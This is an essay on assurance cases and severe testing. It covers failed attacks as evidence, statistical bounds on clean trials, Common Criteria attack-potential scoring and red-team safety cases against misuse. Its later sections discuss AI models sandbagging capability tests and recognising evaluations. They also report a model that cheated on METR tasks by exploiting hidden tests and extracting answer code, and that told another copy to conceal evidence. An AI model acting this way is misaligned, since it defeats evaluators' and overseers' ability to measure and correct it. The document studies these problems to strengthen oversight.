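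Gohar and colleagues want each record to state what should cause someone to reopen it. They point out that systems for updating safety cases automatically need people to specify these triggers in advance, and that the people who remember why they dismissed a doubt may have left. A reader could easily miss the need to reopen a defeater on one of their own cards, which concerns a molecular program that has to respond to the order in which its inputs arrive. The program's timing drifted in laboratory experiments, but it stayed within 5% of the prediction after the researchers adjusted the DNA strands and concentrations. The card's status is "mitigated", but the limitations listed further down include the need to recalibrate the program before using it in the field. A developer who checked only the status could take the program out of the laboratory without knowing this.

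## When a failed attempt to break a system counts as evidence

Many refutations rest on someone looking for a flaw and not finding one. Suppose the hospital hires a security team to break into its patient records. The team tries for two weeks and fails, and the hospital wants to use this to refute the defeater "unless an outsider can read the records". The failure counts against the defeater only to the extent that the team was likely to find a way in if one existed. If the team spent the two weeks guessing passwords, it would have failed even if a flaw in the appointment software exposed the records.

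### Popper's risky predictions

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that evidence does little to support a theory if nothing could have counted against it. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. Adler could have explained any child's behaviour with his theory, so one more explained case did not support it.

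In the same year, photographs of an eclipse tested Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight. If the stars had appeared in their usual places, Einstein's theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that evidence should count only when it comes from "a serious but unsuccessful attempt to falsify the theory". He added that people have to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

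Bloomfield and colleagues compare defeaters in an argument to falsification in science. The comparison is useful, but writing down a defeater is not yet an attempt to show that it is true. Popper's requirement that such attempts be "serious" is also vague. Some readers take him to mean that the testers must be sincere, but a sincere team with the wrong tools will still miss the flaw.

### Mayo's severity requirement

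The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges a test by its ability to expose flaws rather than by the testers' sincerity. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) starts with the minimal rule that a result is "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with a claim and had little or no chance of exposing the claim's flaws.

Her example is a set of clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. More than 100 patients signed up for cancer treatment chosen by a model that was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for them. Researchers check such a model by testing its predictions on data they held back while building it. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept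 the test data properly separate from the data used to build the model, its predictions were no better than chance. A hospital would do much the same as the developers if it dismissed every successful break-in as "out of scope" and reported that the other attempts had failed.

The full requirement has two parts, which Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, restates. Data warrant a hypothesis H only if:

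- (S1) H agrees with the data, and
- (S2) with high probability, H would not have passed the test so well if H were false.

The severity of a test is the probability in S2. It depends on the claim, the test and the result, so we can't call a test severe without saying which claim it tests. Two weeks of password guessing might severely test the claim that staff use strong passwords, but it barely tests the claim that the appointment software is secure.

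### Putting a number on a failed attack

The British statistician I. J. Good gave a formula for a confirmation measure, in which P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence E if the claim C is true:

weight of evidence = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

A value of zero means that E is equally likely whether C is true or false, so it isn't evidence for or against C. Let C be "the records system is sound" and E be "the team fails to break in". Suppose a sound system survives the attack with probability 0.99. (It isn't 1 because the team might mistake something harmless for a break-in.) The probability that a flawed system survives depends on how good the attack is. Multiplying the odds that the system is sound by the ratio inside the brackets gives the updated odds.

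| | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sound system survives | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance that a flawed system survives | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ratio | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Weight of evidence (base 10) | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Probability that the system is sound, starting from 50% | 52% | 91% |
| Probability that the system is sound, starting from 10% | 11% | 52% |

The hospital would get the same report in both columns, "we could not get in". A failed weak attack should hardly change anyone's mind, while a failed strong one raises an even chance to about 91%. The result also depends on the starting probability. In the last row, where the hospital has good reason to think its system is probably flawed, even a failed strong attack would leave the question almost open.

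Weights of evidence add up when the attacks are independent, so about 24 independent weak attacks would provide as much evidence as one strong attack. If 24 teams all guess the same passwords, however, their attacks are not independent. Once one team has failed, the others are almost certain to fail too, so their reports add almost no evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures such as Good's to check that the weight of evidence for a claim crosses some threshold, and they allow the check to be informal. That seems sensible, since the 0.9 and the 0.1 are usually guesses. Even to make a rough guess, the team has to say how often its attack would miss a real flaw.

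### How far clean trials can go

When each trial is a random sample of ordinary use, simple statistics can replace the guess. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n trials, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 at that confidence, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

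Severity gives the same bound from the other direction. Mayo's rule for negative results is that failing to find an effect is good evidence that the effect is small only if a larger one would probably have shown up. After 1,000 clean trials, the severity for four different claims is:

| Claim about the failure rate | Chance that 1,000 trials would have exposed a system at this limit |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% |
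| Below 3 in 1,000 | 95% |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

The clean record agrees with all four claims, but it is good evidence for only the first two.

The most critical systems would need an impractical amount of failure-free testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini say the most frequently quoted requirement is probably the one for civil airliners, of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour (a figure that excludes software faults). By the 3/n rule, showing this for any component would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce the time to about 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, argued at about the same time that treating software as a black box and modelling its internal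 structure would both require impractical amounts of testing.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest level, although its authors recognise that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Testing can still support part of the argument, but the rest has to rest on other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof.

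One possible way around the limit is to know something about the faults. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, examine testability, which is roughly how likely a test is to make a faulty program fail. Suppose engineers know that any fault in a program would make it fail at least 1% of independent tests. A faulty program would then have at most about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If the program passes them all, the engineers could argue that it has no faults at all, which is a much stronger claim than a failure rate below 1%. But it is hard to know that every fault would cause failures that often, and aircraft builders worry about faults that appear only once in a billion runs.

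The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials are independent and their inputs are drawn at random. Thirty thousand trials with nearly the same input are closer to one trial than to 30,000, and the bound doesn't apply when someone searches for the worst input.

### The dispute between Bayesians and severe testers

Good's measure and Mayo's requirement both depend on how easily a flawed system could have passed, but their supporters disagree about what else matters. Bayesians treat evidence as something that changes the probability of a claim, and many measure its strength with the ratio in Good's formula, often called a Bayes factor.

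Mayo objects that an analyst can make the ratio look impressive by choosing a weak alternative. Seeing one white swan is impossible if all swans are black and likely if 90% of them are white. The ratio is therefore infinite in favour of "90% of swans are white", although one bird is hardly a test of that figure. In the same way, the hospital could compare "the system is sound" with "the administrator's password is 'password'". Two weeks of failed attacks would favour the first enormously, even though they had ruled out only one bad password.

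Good's formula avoids this by comparing C with "not C", which covers every possible flaw. But the analyst then has to estimate how likely each flaw is and average over all of them, including ones nobody has thought of. Working on one defeater at a time is easier because a question like "What is the chance that this team would have missed a default password?" has a fairly clear answer, unlike "What is the chance that they would have missed whatever is wrong?"

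Mayo also objects that the ratio ignores how the testers arrived at their result. Suppose a flawed system survives each team's attack with probability 0.1, and the hospital hires ten independent teams but publishes only the report of one that failed to break it. At least one team would fail about 65% of the time, so a reader who puts 0.1 into the formula greatly overestimates how strongly the report supports the system's safety.

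A Bayesian can reasonably reply that the reader has learned only that at least one of ten teams failed, and that the right probability to use is therefore 0.65. If the hospital published all ten reports, the nine successful break-ins would settle the matter under either approach, so both sides have reason to demand the full record.

Mayo and many Bayesians still disagree when nothing is hidden. Many Bayesians hold that once all the data are known, it doesn't matter whether the researcher planned to stop there or kept going until the result looked good. Mayo points out that in a standard test, a researcher who can keep sampling indefinitely is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. She also distrusts hypotheses constructed to fit the data. A Bayesian can give such a hypothesis a low prior probability, but she thinks this misses the problem, which is that the test had little capacity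 to expose errors in the hypothesis, however plausible the hypothesis sounds.

This matters for safety cases because a team often repairs an argument by claiming less. Suppose the attackers get in through a laptop on a ward, and the hospital narrows its claim to "nobody can read the records from outside the building". Popper warned that people can always rescue a theory by adjusting it after the fact, which lowers its scientific status. The hospital's narrower claim has passed a real test if the attackers spent most of the two weeks attacking from outside. But if they found the laptop on the first morning and stopped, the claim fits the results only because the hospital wrote it to fit them.

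In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2023) argue that Mayo's account of severity neglects the research context and how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. They think severity matters because a specific, risky prediction raises the expected value of the evidence, and that Bayesians can capture this with their own tools. In one of Mayo's examples, a body of water has a measured mean temperature of 152°F, with a standard error of one degree. The claim that the true mean is above 151°F has a severity of 84%, and the claim that it is above 153°F has a severity of 16%. Van Dongen and his colleagues object that these figures would be the same whether the normal temperature was 150°F or 100°F. Mayo replies that if it were 100°F, a reading so far above normal would make a sensible researcher suspect the thermometer.

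Her answer is reasonable, but the objection has some force for safety work. If a carefully designed system and a neglected one pass the same test, people should be more confident in the first, and severity alone doesn't express that difference. Mayo herself says that "well tested" and "probable" are different goals, and that people can pursue both. In a safety case, severity seems the better guide to whether a test has refuted a particular defeater, but someone deciding whether to use the system also needs to know how likely it was to be flawed in the first place.

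### Making the test severe

Under either account, the hospital needs to know how often its attackers would miss a real flaw. To measure this, engineers can plant 20 known weaknesses in a copy of the records system and give the copy to the security team without saying what or where they are. If the team finds 18, its miss rate is about 10%, as in the strong attack above. If it finds two, its miss rate is about 90%, and its failure to break into the real system is very weak evidence that the system is secure.

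Twenty planted flaws give only a rough estimate of a team's miss rate. If the team finds 18, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. At 32%, the same clean report would raise an even chance to only 76%, rather than 91%. As with flaws planted to check a reviewing model, a good score also applies only to the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant. A poor score is more informative, because it shows that the attack was weak.

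Varying the attackers helps with this. After one team of programmers has tried, a team of former nurses with modest technical skills might find ways in that a second team of programmers would miss. Two teams that each miss 10% of flaws would together miss 1% if their blind spots were unrelated, but still 10% if they missed the same flaws. The hospital can check for shared blind spots by counting the planted flaws that both teams missed.

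The hospital should also write down in advance what would count as a break. For example, it should decide whether attackers who see a list of appointment times but no names have read patient records. Someone who decides this afterwards, knowing that a "yes" will delay the opening of a new ward, may be tempted to say no. Popper made the same demand for criteria of refutation, and setting them in advance would have made it harder for the Duke researchers to discard awkward samples.

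Finally, the attackers need to record how long they worked, what access they had, what they tried, and what they gave up on. "We found nothing" could mean that they tried every route or that they stopped early because the project ran out of money. Without the record, a later reviewer can't judge which flaws the attack could have exposed, or whether it should have caught weaknesses discovered since then.

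### When the system can recognise the test

Unlike a generator, an AI model might behave differently because someone is testing it. This matters especially for an inability argument, in which a model is claimed to be safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. The usual evidence is that the model failed a test of that capability.

Suppose a model without the capability fails the test with probability 0.99, and a capable model that tries its best fails with probability 0.1. If the model is initially as likely to be incapable as capable, a failure raises the probability that it is incapable from 50% to 91%. But if there is a 30% chance that a capable model would sandbag (underperform on purpose) and fail, a capable model's overall chance of failing rises from 0.1 to 0.37. The same failure then raises the probability that the model is incapable to only 73%. The possibility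 of sandbagging makes the test much less severe, even if the evaluators did nothing wrong.

Sandbagging is an undermining defeater, because it makes the score an unreliable measure of what the model can do. Awareness of being tested is often an undercutting defeater. An evaluator might correctly observe that a model behaved well in 1,000 scenarios, but if the model recognised them as tests, this may not show how it will behave in real use. More scenarios of the same kind wouldn't help, because even 30,000 of them would only give a tighter bound, by the 3/n rule, on how often the model misbehaves when it recognises a test.

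As with planted flaws, a developer can test evaluators by training some copies of a model to hide a capability, mixing them with copies that lack it, and asking the evaluators to tell them apart. If the evaluators can't, a low score on their test is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. Even if they can, they have only shown that they can detect the kind of hiding the developer knew how to train.

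### A measurement that depends on how cheating is scored

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need to complete software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

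The estimate depends enormously on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is about 24 times as long, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

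Suppose a safety case claimed that the model can't reliably complete software tasks that would take a person more than a 40-hour week, and cited 11.3 hours as evidence. The undermining defeater would be "but the estimate depends on how cheating attempts are scored". The difference in scoring is enough to change the verdict, since two of the three estimates are above 40 hours. METR already had a standard scoring method, which protects against choosing a convenient answer afterwards but doesn't make the answer right. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't do the task honestly, and scoring it as a success assumes it could, but the attempt doesn't show which is true. Discarding the attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

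METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so the defeater is sustained. A team could repair the evidence by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again, or it could base the claim on other evidence, as METR did. METR used other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It didn't believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That may well be right, but the conclusion rests partly on the developer's scores and not on METR's own measurement.

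METR's judgement also doesn't quite support the claim in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, that no model in the GPT-5.6 family reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement. A model could reach "High" without reaching "Critical", the higher threshold, so anyone who cites METR's judgement for OpenAI's claim needs further evidence.

### Why fewer visible faults could be bad news

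GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made it look more capable, whereas sandbagging would make it look less capable. METR did not report any sandbagging, but it did observe substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model also tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence that it was not acting as its developers intended.

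METR found this partly reassuring. OpenAI had caught the misbehaviour, and METR thought this suggested it would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI's monitoring of models used inside the company and its decision not to train against the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. If developers penalise bad intentions that appear there, a model may learn to stop writing them down.

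The observed misbehaviour tests the monitors as deliberately planted flaws would, and it has the same limitation. It shows that the monitors can catch clumsy cheating, but successful concealment would not appear in the list of incidents, so nobody can tell from the list how often it happens. METR's inference from overt misbehaviour to more dangerous, better hidden kinds is the weakest part of its reasoning, and METR seems to recognise this. It says that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they may have learned to evade detection.

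METR says what would make a clean record reassuring, so it is not in the position of Popper's Adler. The record's strength as evidence depends on how likely the monitors were to catch a model that was hiding something. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release can't establish this likelihood, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The terms of the evaluation also limit how much a reader can infer from it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that their review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The absence of bad news is weaker evidence of safety when the developer could have blocked such news, even if, as METR reports here, the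 developer did not do so.

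## Arguing security against an intelligent attacker

The 3/n bound works only when nobody is choosing the inputs. Suppose the hospital's appointment software reveals patient records whenever someone types a particular twelve-character string. Staff could use the software for decades without typing it, but an attacker who has worked out the string can make the software fail every time. Thirty thousand staff sessions without a failure would be good evidence about later staff sessions, but almost no evidence about the attacker's sessions.

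An attacker also makes an incomplete list of defeaters more dangerous. If the engineers overlook sediment in the fuel tank, the hospital may be lucky and never have a long blackout, but an attacker looks for whatever the engineers overlooked. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a paper on attacks against neural networks, treats cost as an attacker's most important measure of an attack. If a completely different attack is cheaper, she will probably use that one. If a hospital blocks 39 of the 40 ways into its records, she may just use the fortieth. The paper also warns that a fixed defence can give a false sense of security, since an attacker who learns how it works can change her attack to get round it.

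The written argument may also help the attacker. An eliminative argument ends in a list of doubts that the team has accepted, and the attacker could use that list to decide where to start.

### Security assurance cases

A security assurance case has a top claim about security, usually confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (they can't alter it) or availability (they can't stop the system from working). Authors can argue for such a claim from the system's behaviour, from compliance with a standard, or from the bottom up, by going through potential vulnerabilities and showing that none is a problem. The bottom-up approach is close to eliminative argumentation, with vulnerabilities as the defeaters.

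Research on these cases is fairly young. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) was, as far as its authors knew, the first systematic review of the literature on both the arguments and the evidence. It cites Nair and colleagues' earlier review of safety evidence, which found that most assessments of that evidence were qualitative. Later work, such as *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), applies the approach to cars. If security evidence is also assessed mostly qualitatively, a reviewer may often face a verdict such as "well protected", which is hard to dispute because it doesn't specify the attacker.

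### What an attacker changes in a safety case

Many systems need a single argument for safety and security together. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. They took an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump and asked how each claim would change if someone might attack the device. The hazards stay the same, since an overdose is just as harmful whether a fault or an intruder causes it. But the pump's makers have to re-estimate the likelihood of an accident, because the original estimate didn't account for deliberate attacks.

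| Claim about the pump | What the possibility of an attack adds |
|---|---|
| It delivers its service | The case must describe possible attackers and their resources, and argue that nobody can use the pump to attack other systems |
| The pump that arrives is equivalent to the one the evaluators tested | Somebody may have tampered with it on the way |
| The makers have dealt with its vulnerabilities | A software tool might insert malicious code or deliberately leave out a finding |
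| It will stay OK in future | Protections weaken as attackers and technology improve, which may shorten the pump's working life |
| It keeps information confidential (a new claim) | Leaked details of the product, the project or the tools could help an attacker |

An intelligent attacker makes some familiar doubts harder to settle. A safety engineer who doubts a static analysis tool can test it on programs with known errors, but a sabotaged tool might pass that test and still hide one particular flaw. An attacker can also undermine an argument that relies on several independent barriers. For example, two alarms may rarely break at the same time, but they are not independent if someone can switch off both with one stolen password.

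Security measures can also make a system less safe. A pump that locks after three wrong passwords keeps out an intruder but might also keep out a nurse in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues expect such trade-offs and think it will be difficult to show that the security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British standard for safety.

Keeping the security argument confidential conflicts with the earlier advice to keep old defeaters visible. A reasonable compromise is to publish the claims and the structure of the argument but show the residual doubts only to reviewers who agree to keep them secret, though the public then has to trust those reviewers.

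Official advice now calls for safety cases to cover security. NPSA's *Security-informed safety*, from the British government's protective security authority, calls a safety case that doesn't "incomplete and unconvincing". SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from a British club for safety engineers, offers a framework for arguing safety and security together and notes that little guidance exists on how to do this.

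### Scoring the effort an attack requires

No finite amount of testing can show that nobody will ever break into a system. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products (ISO/IEC 15408), replaces this claim with one about effort. Attack potential is a point score for the effort an attack requires. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives points for five factors:

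| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a fortnight 2, up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for limits of two, three, four, five and six months; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted (shared under a confidentiality agreement) 3, sensitive (known only to certain teams) 7, critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
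| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy (under a day) 1, moderate (under a month) 4, difficult (a month or more) 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

The window of opportunity also depends on how many samples of the product the attacker needs. The window has a fifth setting, "none", for an attack that can't succeed because it requires more access than the attacker can get. The methodology's example is an attack that takes two weeks in a building where regular patrols would catch the intruder sooner.

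The total falls into one of five bands, and the band determines which of the five levels of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5) a product can still pass if the attack works.

| Total points | Attack potential required | Highest level the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
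| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Evaluators list the possible attacks, score each one, and run penetration tests where they need to confirm their analysis. They then check the score of every attack that succeeded, and the product fails if any of those scores is too low.

The evaluators' search also becomes more thorough at higher levels. At the two lowest levels they need only keep up with well-known sources, such as security bulletins. From AVA_VAN.3 upward they must also search conference papers and university theses, and at the top two levels they must plan a methodical search of all the design evidence.

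### One attack, worked through

Suppose an attacker wants to read the hospital's patient records. The attack would take her three weeks in total. She is an expert in this kind of software, and she has a design document that the supplier shares only under a confidentiality agreement. She also needs several days at a terminal on a ward, and an ordinary laptop.

| Factor | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
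| Time | Under one month | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| Total | Moderate | 17 |

If the attack works, the records system can still pass AVA_VAN.3, but it fails AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. This result uses the points in the 2022 methodology. A new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects the 2022 edition, and some of its corrections are mandatory. Anyone who quotes a score should therefore say which edition and corrections it follows.

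The score turns the claim "nobody can break into the records" into "no attack scoring below 20 points succeeds", which is what AVA_VAN.4 requires. The exact defeater of this claim is "some attack scoring below 20 points succeeds". The 17-point attack shows that the defeater is true, which refutes the claim. If the evaluators find no such attack, their search supports the claim only to the extent that it was severe.

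The level also determines which attacks the evaluators look for. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, explains in *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment* that an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation would not consider attacks in the Moderate band or above. So if the hospital buys a product with an AVA_VAN.2 certificate, the certificate is no evidence that a 17-point attack doesn't exist.

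The points also roughly measure how much publishing the argument would help an attacker. If the hospital puts the restricted design document online, the attack's score drops by 3 points to 14, which is still Moderate. If the attack had needed sensitive information, it would have scored 21, and publishing that information would have moved it from High to Moderate.

### Disagreement, combined attacks and old ratings

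Two competent evaluators can score the same attack differently. If one thinks a merely proficient attacker could do it in two weeks, the total falls from 17 to 12, and the product fails AVA_VAN.3 too. If another thinks the design document counts as sensitive, the total rises to 21 and the product passes AVA_VAN.4.

Even the methodology's own example is open to dispute. Someone guesses a user's number code of at least four digits at a terminal that allows 60 guesses an hour. There are 5,026 possible four-digit codes, so the average attack takes about 42 hours. The example lists the access as easy and the total as 1 point, but the time alone is worth 1 point and easy access adds another, which makes 2. A strict reader would choose "moderate" access and get 5, because "easy" means under a day of access. Another reader could call the access unlimited, because nobody guards the terminals, and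 get 1. The example then places an attack worth 1 point below Basic, although the table puts everything from 0 to 9 in the Basic band. The disagreement doesn't matter here, because the product fails at every level anyway, but it would matter for a score near the edge of a band.

The Common Criteria Maintenance Board admits that the values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies. Specialists have done this for several technologies. For example, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) treats the number of device samples an attacker needs as a separate factor. Such guidance should reduce disagreement within one kind of product, though evaluators must still judge who counts as an expert. Because the score is itemised, two evaluators who reach totals of 12 and 21 can compare their five numbers and argue about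 the ones that differ.

Scoring attacks one at a time can also miss the danger of combining them. The methodology warns that several vulnerabilities may each be scored as hard to exploit yet together make the product easier to break, since one can open the way to another. It leaves it to the evaluator to allow for this. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, says in slides comparing the general scale with the one for smartcards that multi-part attacks are "not really considered". The slides also call the scaling of attacks catastrophic. An expert might spend three weeks breaking into one device and then publish a program that breaks into a million others. The smartcard scale scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, which makes this danger easier to see.

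A newly published tool can immediately make a rating obsolete. Suppose someone releases a program that lets a layman carry out the attack on the hospital's records in an hour. The scores for time, expertise, knowledge and equipment all fall to 0, and the score for window of opportunity falls to 1 because an hour's access is enough. The total drops from 17 points to 1, although the hospital's software hasn't changed.

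AI could have a similar effect across many attacks at once. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) focuses on the stages of an attack that have been limited by human ingenuity, time or specialised skills. In the 17-point attack, time and expertise account for 10 points. If AI assistance removed both, the attack would score 7 and drop two bands to Basic.

The usual response to ageing is reassessment. Bloomfield and colleagues ask authors to review the claim that a system will stay OK over several time periods, and to record what they assumed about attackers. In the European certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, handling newly discovered vulnerabilities has become a key part of keeping a certificate. According to its *Liaison Statement* (2026), the international working group responsible for the methodology, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, is also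 merging two standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, partly in response to new European laws. These measures work best for weaknesses that somebody reports. A general improvement in attackers' tools may not lead to a report about any particular product, so a safety case that relies on a rating should also give the rating an expiry date.

### A safety case built on red-team effort

AI developers face the same problem when people try to get dangerous help from a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. An inability argument claims that the model lacks the dangerous capability, while the other kind accepts that the model has it and relies on mitigations. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the second kind in detail for a hypothetical developer,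 whose safeguards include training the model to refuse, software that screens requests and answers, identity checks, and banning accounts.

The developer measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team, whom the developer pays to defeat the safeguards, tries to get useful answers to them. Each member's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer adds time to a member's score instead of banning their account, because bans would keep interrupting the test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban.

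Clymer and colleagues then convert effort into risk. For a given set-up, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards shift the success curve later, because an attacker has to spend extra time evading them. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, because a safeguarded assistant would then never appear to add any risk.)

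As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose ten people a year make an attempt, and anyone who persists to the end has a 10% chance of success.

| | Time needed | Share who would persist | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 year | 2% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 days | 40% | 0.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 days | 5% | 0.05 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.38 successes a year to 0.03. The developer multiplies the reduced figure by the damage per success and compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand. This goes further than the Common Criteria, which score the effort an attack takes but don't estimate how many people would be willing to make it. However, the method relies on guesses about attackers' persistence, which come from surveying experts. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.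 They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

The red team has to be at least as good as the attackers. The case covers only novice attackers, individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success, and gives them no company shares that might tempt them to go easy. Training the safeguards on the red team's attempts could make them good at stopping only that team, so the developer does this only through the same patching it uses after release.

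One defeater is that being better than the average novice may not be enough. One skilled outsider could publish a method that every novice can then use, which is the scaling problem again. Clymer and colleagues partly answer this by continuing the evaluation after release, with the red team watching the internet and black markets for new methods. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, risk crosses the threshold three months after the appearance of a method that defeats all the safeguards, so the one-month deadline is soon enough. But the three months come from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues accept that this approach would not work for harms that take only a few days or a few requests.

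Another claim in the case is that the model behaves in the evaluation as it will after release. This rests partly on a May 2025 judgement that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A year later, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. That doesn't show that a model would help attackers only after release, but it is a good reason to reopen the doubt. The case also assumes that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm by itself, so the argument would need rebuilding for a model that could.

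### When the model is the possible attacker

The most direct way to extend attack potential to AI is to rate attacks on AI systems. The standards group is drafting ISO/IEC 25959, which will provide a table of points for deep-learning systems that recognise images, such as those used in face recognition and self-driving cars. The attacker in that standard is still a person. A brief literature search found no proposal for rating a model itself as the attacker, but this is only weak evidence that none exists.

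The hospital's 17-point attack shows what such a rating would involve if the possible attacker were instead an AI agent that the hospital uses for administration.

- Time: thirty copies of the agent might finish in a day what would take one copy a month. The methodology doesn't say which to count, so the score could be 0 or 4.
- Expertise: an attack scores more if it needs experts in several fields, because such people are hard to bring together. A single model may have all the expertise already.
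- Knowledge: the design document may be among the files the agent works with.
- Window of opportunity: the agent uses the records system all day as part of its job.
- Equipment: the agent has whatever tools the hospital gave it.

On the least favourable reading, every factor scores 0, because the scale measures obstacles that outsiders face and the agent is already past them. The agent could still fail if it is bad at this kind of attack.

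The score also covers only what an attack requires, so somebody has to judge the attacker's abilities separately. For human attackers, whoever writes the security claims assumes a level of ability. A developer could instead test a model's abilities, but the model might deliberately underperform, and the result would apply only until there was a new model or better tools. A red team would help less than it does against novices, because its members would have to be at least as capable as the model. Another copy of the model could serve as the red team, but it might also underperform deliberately.

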